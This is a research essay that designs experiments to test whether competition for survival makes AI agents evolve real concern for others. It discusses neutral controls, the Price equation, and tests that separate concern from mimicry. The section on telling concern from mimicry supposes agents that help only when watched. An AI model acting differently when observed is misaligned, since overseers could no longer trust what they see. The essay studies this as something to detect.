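Evidence for the hypothesis would have to show that agents that start out indifferent and compete for survival come to help others, to their own disadvantage, more often than agents whose survival is decided by lottery. It would also have to show that this help comes from concern and extends to people as well as other agents. Nobody has run an experiment that checks all of this, but earlier studies provide many of the methods needed.

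### Five claims in one

The hypothesis combines five claims, and each could be false even if the others were true:

1. Empathy or contextual sensitivity appears, meaning that later generations show more of it than the first.
2. Selection caused the increase, rather than learning, chance or a bias in how agents are copied.
3. The trait did not come from human text or from instructions.
4. The trait includes concern for others as well as skill at predicting them.
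5. It extends to humans.

Contextual sensitivity needs its own score, which an experimenter could calculate by subtracting how often an agent helps partners in mild need from how often it helps those in great need. An agent that helps in 80 percent of cases of great need and 30 percent of cases of mild need would score 50, while one that helps 70 percent of the time regardless of need would score zero.

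Instructions can produce kind behaviour by themselves. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues put a ban on theft and violence in the town's constitution, in each agent's prompt and in the tool descriptions, so peaceful conduct there may just be obedience. Leaving out such rules doesn't remove the human influence. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents cooperated, hoarded and fought without instructions on how to behave. The paper attributes this to pretraining, which it compares to "genetic memory".

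### Controls with random survival

A trait can spread by luck, especially in a small population. Artificial-life researchers therefore use neutral controls, in which agents live and die at random. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) describes one for Echo, a simulation whose agents fight, trade and mate. Whenever an agent was born or died in Echo, a randomly chosen member of a "neutral shadow" population reproduced or died too. The shadow had the same mutation rate, but its members' genes had no effect on whether they reproduced or died. If a variant lasts longer in the real population than variants do in the shadow, selection is the likely reason.

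Echo's variants lasted about as long as the shadow's when its agents rarely interacted and lost few resources, but much longer when they interacted often and lost more. At very high mutation rates the difference disappeared, because offspring hardly resembled their parents. A simulation can therefore have births, deaths and competition even when selection has almost no effect.

One problem with using a shadow is that after many generations it contains quite different variants from the real population, which makes the two harder to compare. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics* proposes reducing this problem by restarting the shadow now and then from a copy of the real population.

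*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on language models that included a neutral control. Populations of 20 agents solved arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and another charged them 1 unit for every token, or word fragment, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The neutral condition had no money, and agents were picked at random both for removal and to supply new prompts.

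| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random survival | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points under random survival, about half the rise in the market with fines. The agents had no memory and got no feedback, so learning can't explain this rise. With ten runs per condition, it could be chance. Another possible explanation is that Claude tends to add detail when it rewrites a prompt, which may lead agents to show more working.

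A language model that rewrites prompts could add kindness in the same way, and an experimenter without a neutral control would attribute that kindness to selection. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out such a bias in their study of generosity. The initial models and prompts may also favour cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

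### One experiment for the whole claim

The habitat could resemble the one in *The Energy Society* (2026), where agents use up a limited token budget as they think and act, and stop operating when it runs out. Agents would regularly meet partners in varying degrees of need, including relatives, unrelated agents and human users. Helping would use part of an agent's budget.

Offspring would inherit a small set of adjustable weights, copied with random noise, and start with a blank memory. No language model would rewrite anything, because that would bring human text back in through the mutations. The instructions would explain the controls without mentioning kindness or survival.

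The experiment would vary both the starting model and the way agents are chosen to die or be copied. Half the populations would start with an ordinary pretrained model, and the other half with a model trained on code, mathematics and technical descriptions, with stories, letters, conversations and advice removed. Within each half, some populations would undergo selection, so that agents with more coins left more copies and bankrupt agents died. In the rest, a lottery would pick which agents died and which were copied, with the same number of births and deaths as under selection.

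Lottery agents would still run short of coins, and a bankrupt one would have to wait for a small allowance before acting again, so they would face scarcity without selection. If shared hardship is enough to make agents care for each other, as the scarcity route implies, the lottery agents should become more caring too.

A fifth group would be ordinary pretrained agents that developers had fine-tuned to be considerate. They would live under the lottery and take the same tests as the other groups. Including them would test the forum author's expectation that evolved agents are better than trained ones.

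| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Helping rises under selection but not the lottery, even without social text | Selection produced the trait, and human text did not supply it |
| Helping rises under selection only in ordinary pretrained agents | Selection probably spread a disposition that came from human text |
| Helping rises equally under selection and the lottery | Learning, shared scarcity or biased copying is the likely cause |
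| Helping is high from the first generation and stays there | Pretraining explains it, though selection may have preserved it |
| Helping falls under selection but not the lottery | Survival pressure works against helping in this habitat |
| Agents help only their own relatives | Kin selection is the likely explanation, and the claim about humans fails |
| Fine-tuned agents do as well on every test | Evolution has no demonstrated advantage over training |

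An experiment could also vary the strength of selection. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same copying rule as Gupta and colleagues' simple agents, in which one number, here called β, sets how strongly a peer's success affects the chance of copying it. If β is 0, copying is random. An experimenter could use a similar rule to decide whose weights spread, and run populations at several values of β. If selection causes helping, helping should generally rise faster at higher values of β, and a steady trend would be harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between two groups.

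The experiment would need many separate populations. In eight of Pilgrim and colleagues' ten runs with a charge per token, all the final agents descended from one founder. Twenty agents with the same founder count as little more than one observation, and the single line of tame foxes has the same weakness. Several dozen populations per group would be safer, since ten runs were too few to settle whether even a 29-point rise was real.

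Removing human social text would be the hardest part. Programmers thank each other in code comments, and manuals warn readers about injuries, so some traces would remain. The experimenters would therefore have to test the first generation for helping before selection began. Starting from random weights would avoid this problem, and concern for humans would be most convincing in agents evolved this way. But the ones researchers have evolved so far are far too simple to deal with users, which makes such concern hard to test.

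Helping could fail to evolve even in a habitat that favours it, because mutation might never produce it. André and Nolfi's robots never evolved reciprocity, but it spread once the experimenters added robots that already had it. Adding a few helpful agents to the population would be a similar test here. If they multiply, the habitat favours helping and mutation hadn't produced it. If they die out, the habitat doesn't favour their kind of helping.

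### How much of the change came from selection?

The Price equation divides the change in a population's average into a part associated with selection and a part that arises between parents and offspring. Let z be how often a lineage helps, w how many offspring it leaves, and Δz how much the offspring's rate of helping differs from the parent's. A bar marks an average. Then

change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + average of (w × Δz)/w̄

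The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if lineages that help more also leave more offspring.

Suppose half the lineages help in 20 percent of their opportunities and leave 1 offspring each, while the other half help in 60 percent and leave 1.5. The average rate of helping is 40 percent. The average of offspring times rate of helping (w × z) is (1 × 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.60)/2 = 0.55, and the product of the two averages is 1.25 × 0.40 = 0.50. The covariance is the difference, 0.05, and dividing it by the average number of offspring, 1.25, gives 0.04. If offspring behave exactly like their parents, selection raises the average rate of helping from 40 to 44 percent.

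Suppose that agents help in 40 percent of their opportunities, the next generation helps in 55 percent, and selection accounts for only 4 of the 15 points. The other 11 came from learning or altered inheritance, but an experimenter who saw only the total rise might attribute all of it to selection. Experimenters could separate learning from inheritance by testing newborns before they meet other agents. If newborns help 44 percent of the time and adults 55 percent, the agents learned to help more. If newborns already help 55 percent of the time, the extra 11 points came from altered inheritance.

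In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, Steven Frank (2011) uses the ratio between selection and transmission to explain when selection can maintain a trait. If selection raises helping by 4 points per generation but faulty copying lowers it by 5, helping declines even though the helpful lineages leave more offspring.

The equation doesn't establish causation. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, stress that it is a statistical identity, and that a trait and reproductive success may both depend on something else. For example, an efficient agent has coins to spare, so it may give more away and also leave more copies. The 4 points would then appear even if helping didn't improve survival. Randomly assigning each agent a rate of helping and counting its copies would separate the two explanations.

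Selection and inheritance can also interact. Suppose the less helpful lineages have offspring just like themselves, while the offspring of the more helpful ones help 78.3 percent of the time. The new average is still 55 percent. If every lineage had left the same number of offspring, the average would have been 49.2 percent, so selection made a difference of 5.8 points. If offspring had matched their parents, the average would have been 44 percent, so altered inheritance made a difference of 11 points. These differences add up to 16.8 points, but the average rose by only 15. Okasha and Otsuka explain that the two contributions don't add up to the total change when the lineages that leave more offspring also change more in transmission.

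Agents that die without reproducing are another difficulty, because they have no offspring to compare with them. Okasha and Otsuka argue that a causal analysis should use the offspring they would have had. Biologists can't observe these hypothetical offspring, but an AI experimenter can make a copy of a deleted agent outside the habitat and test it.

### Selection of and selection for

If selection did increase concern, it could have favoured concern itself or something linked to it. *From Toys to Games* describes Sober's illustration of the difference, a toy containing balls of several sizes and colours. The balls fall through a series of platforms whose holes get narrower towards the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom. Selection *for* small size has then led to selection *of* green balls. Adding small red balls and large green ones would confirm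 that size is what matters, since the small red balls would get through and the large green ones would not.

Pilgrim and colleagues' market, which charged agents per token, produced a by-product of this kind. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Selection favored short answers, and wrong answers came with them because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. One evolved prompt began "You are a silent calculator". Giving the agents a real calculator would break the link between short answers and wrong ones, and the charge per token should then do little harm to accuracy.

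This is direct evidence that selection among language-model agents can change a trait nobody rewarded. It also strengthens the worry that pressure for efficiency would work against empathy.

A similar experiment could test whether concern is a by-product. The experimenters would let agents reproduce according to how accurately they predict a partner's needs. Before deciding who reproduces, they would secretly refund whatever each agent spent on helping and subtract any favours it received in return. Helping would then not affect how many copies an agent left. If helping still increased with predictive skill, and did not increase under the lottery, it would be a by-product.

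The experimenters could estimate the size of this effect beforehand. If agents that predict needs 10 points more accurately also help 3 points more often, and they inherit both traits together, a 20-point gain in accuracy should raise helping by 6 points. They could then stop the refunds. If agents that predict well without helping took over, the by-product would be real but unlikely to last in an economy where agents pay for the help they give.

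Sober's distinction can identify the trait that caused agents to multiply, but it may not show what the agents care about. If a low health bar always meant real need, selection for responding to the bar was also selection for responding to need. Philosophers have tried to use the distinction to decide what a mental state represents, but *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) notes that this use has been seriously criticized. An experimenter would have to separate the bar from the need, for example by pairing an agent with a partner whose bar is full but whose memory is failing.

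### Telling concern from mimicry

Agents' statements about their own values are poor evidence. *MicroVerse* (2026) tracked the moral boundaries that agents wrote for themselves. In one run, a group of ruthless characters gained a net nine boundaries. But after close paraphrases were merged, the net gain in boundaries that protected others was one.

**Unobserved sacrifice.** An agent would find a failing partner that it will never meet again, with no witnesses or visible record, and helping would use up much of its balance. A mimic that keeps track of its audience should walk away. The agent could also switch off the partner's health bar without using any of its balance, an option that would appeal to an agent that only wanted to relieve its own distress. But the agent may not believe that it is alone. The wording also affects how agents behave, as Masumori and Ikegami found when they told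 agents they were in a game. And agents from a habitat where someone was always watching might help out of habit, so the habitat would need both watched and unwatched encounters for a mimic that can tell them apart to have a chance to evolve.

One test is whether agents help with a kind of need they did not evolve to meet. Agents that evolved to give coins to poor partners could, for example, meet a rich partner that is locked out of its own files. An agent with a fixed rule would offer coins or do nothing, while a concerned one would try to find out what would help. Failure is hard to interpret because the agent may care but not understand the problem, so the experimenters should first check that it can predict which action would help. An ordinary pretrained model has already read about most kinds of need, so this test is more informative for agents that were not trained on social text.

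An experiment could present an agent with the same need in a clone, an unrelated agent, a paying user and a person who will never return. This would show whom the agent helps, but not why. Rats and voles often ignore strangers, but their response to familiar animals may still be affective empathy. An agent that helps everyone may just have a crude habit of helping. Human participants would need something real to lose, such as part of their payment, because an agent's behaviour towards a simulated user may not carry over to people.

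*AI Systems Have No Hunger* suggests switching off the hidden auditors and seeing whether the culture lasts. This wouldn't fully remove the survival pressure, because agents would still need coins to survive and so would still benefit from looking good. A proper test would also stop agents from being deleted or copied according to their balance. Even then, an inherited habit of helping would persist for a while, whether or not it came from concern. Telling some agents that their balance no longer matters would be more informative, because an agent that helped only to survive would then have a reason to stop.

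But a language model may respond to the description of a situation without having evolved. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, attacks made up 9 to 14 percent of actions under moderate survival pressure, but disappeared when all agents survived and competed only to reproduce. Testing the starting population under both conditions, before any evolution, would show how much of the response came from pretraining.

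Researchers could find and suppress the internal activity that tracks a partner's need, then see whether the agent stops helping. That result alone would not show concern, because an agent that helps out of calculation also has to track the need. They would have to find a change that stops the helping while the agent still predicts the partner's need accurately. Even then, they might only have disabled a learned rule for when to help.

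*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* switched observation and concern on separately in its agents, so they would be useful for checking the method. If the method can't distinguish coupled agents from uncoupled ones, researchers shouldn't trust it on evolved agents. Success would be encouraging but might not carry over to language models, which are far larger and may not represent concern in one place.

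### How the existing studies score

None of the AI experiments in the table measured whether agents helped humans, so the columns cover the other four claims.

| Study | Did helping increase? | Did selection cause it? | Free of human text and built-in kindness? | Was concern separated from prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | Yes, mainly towards offspring | Probably, but no random-survival control | Yes | No |
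| Waibel and colleagues | Yes, among relatives | Yes | Yes | No |
| André and Nolfi | Yes, among clones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, with matched cooperators or group selection | Partly, alongside learning | Yes | Partly |
| *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* | Yes, with coupling | No, agents learned it | No, coupling was built in | Yes |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Not shown | No | No | No |
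| Akkil and colleagues | Not shown | No, agents left no offspring | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Caring types outlasted selfish ones overall | Partly, but with few runs | No, prompts assigned it | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes, with one model | Unclear, because rewriting may be biased | No | No |
| Suzuki and Arita | It rose and fell | Probably | No | No |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, for accuracy | No | No |
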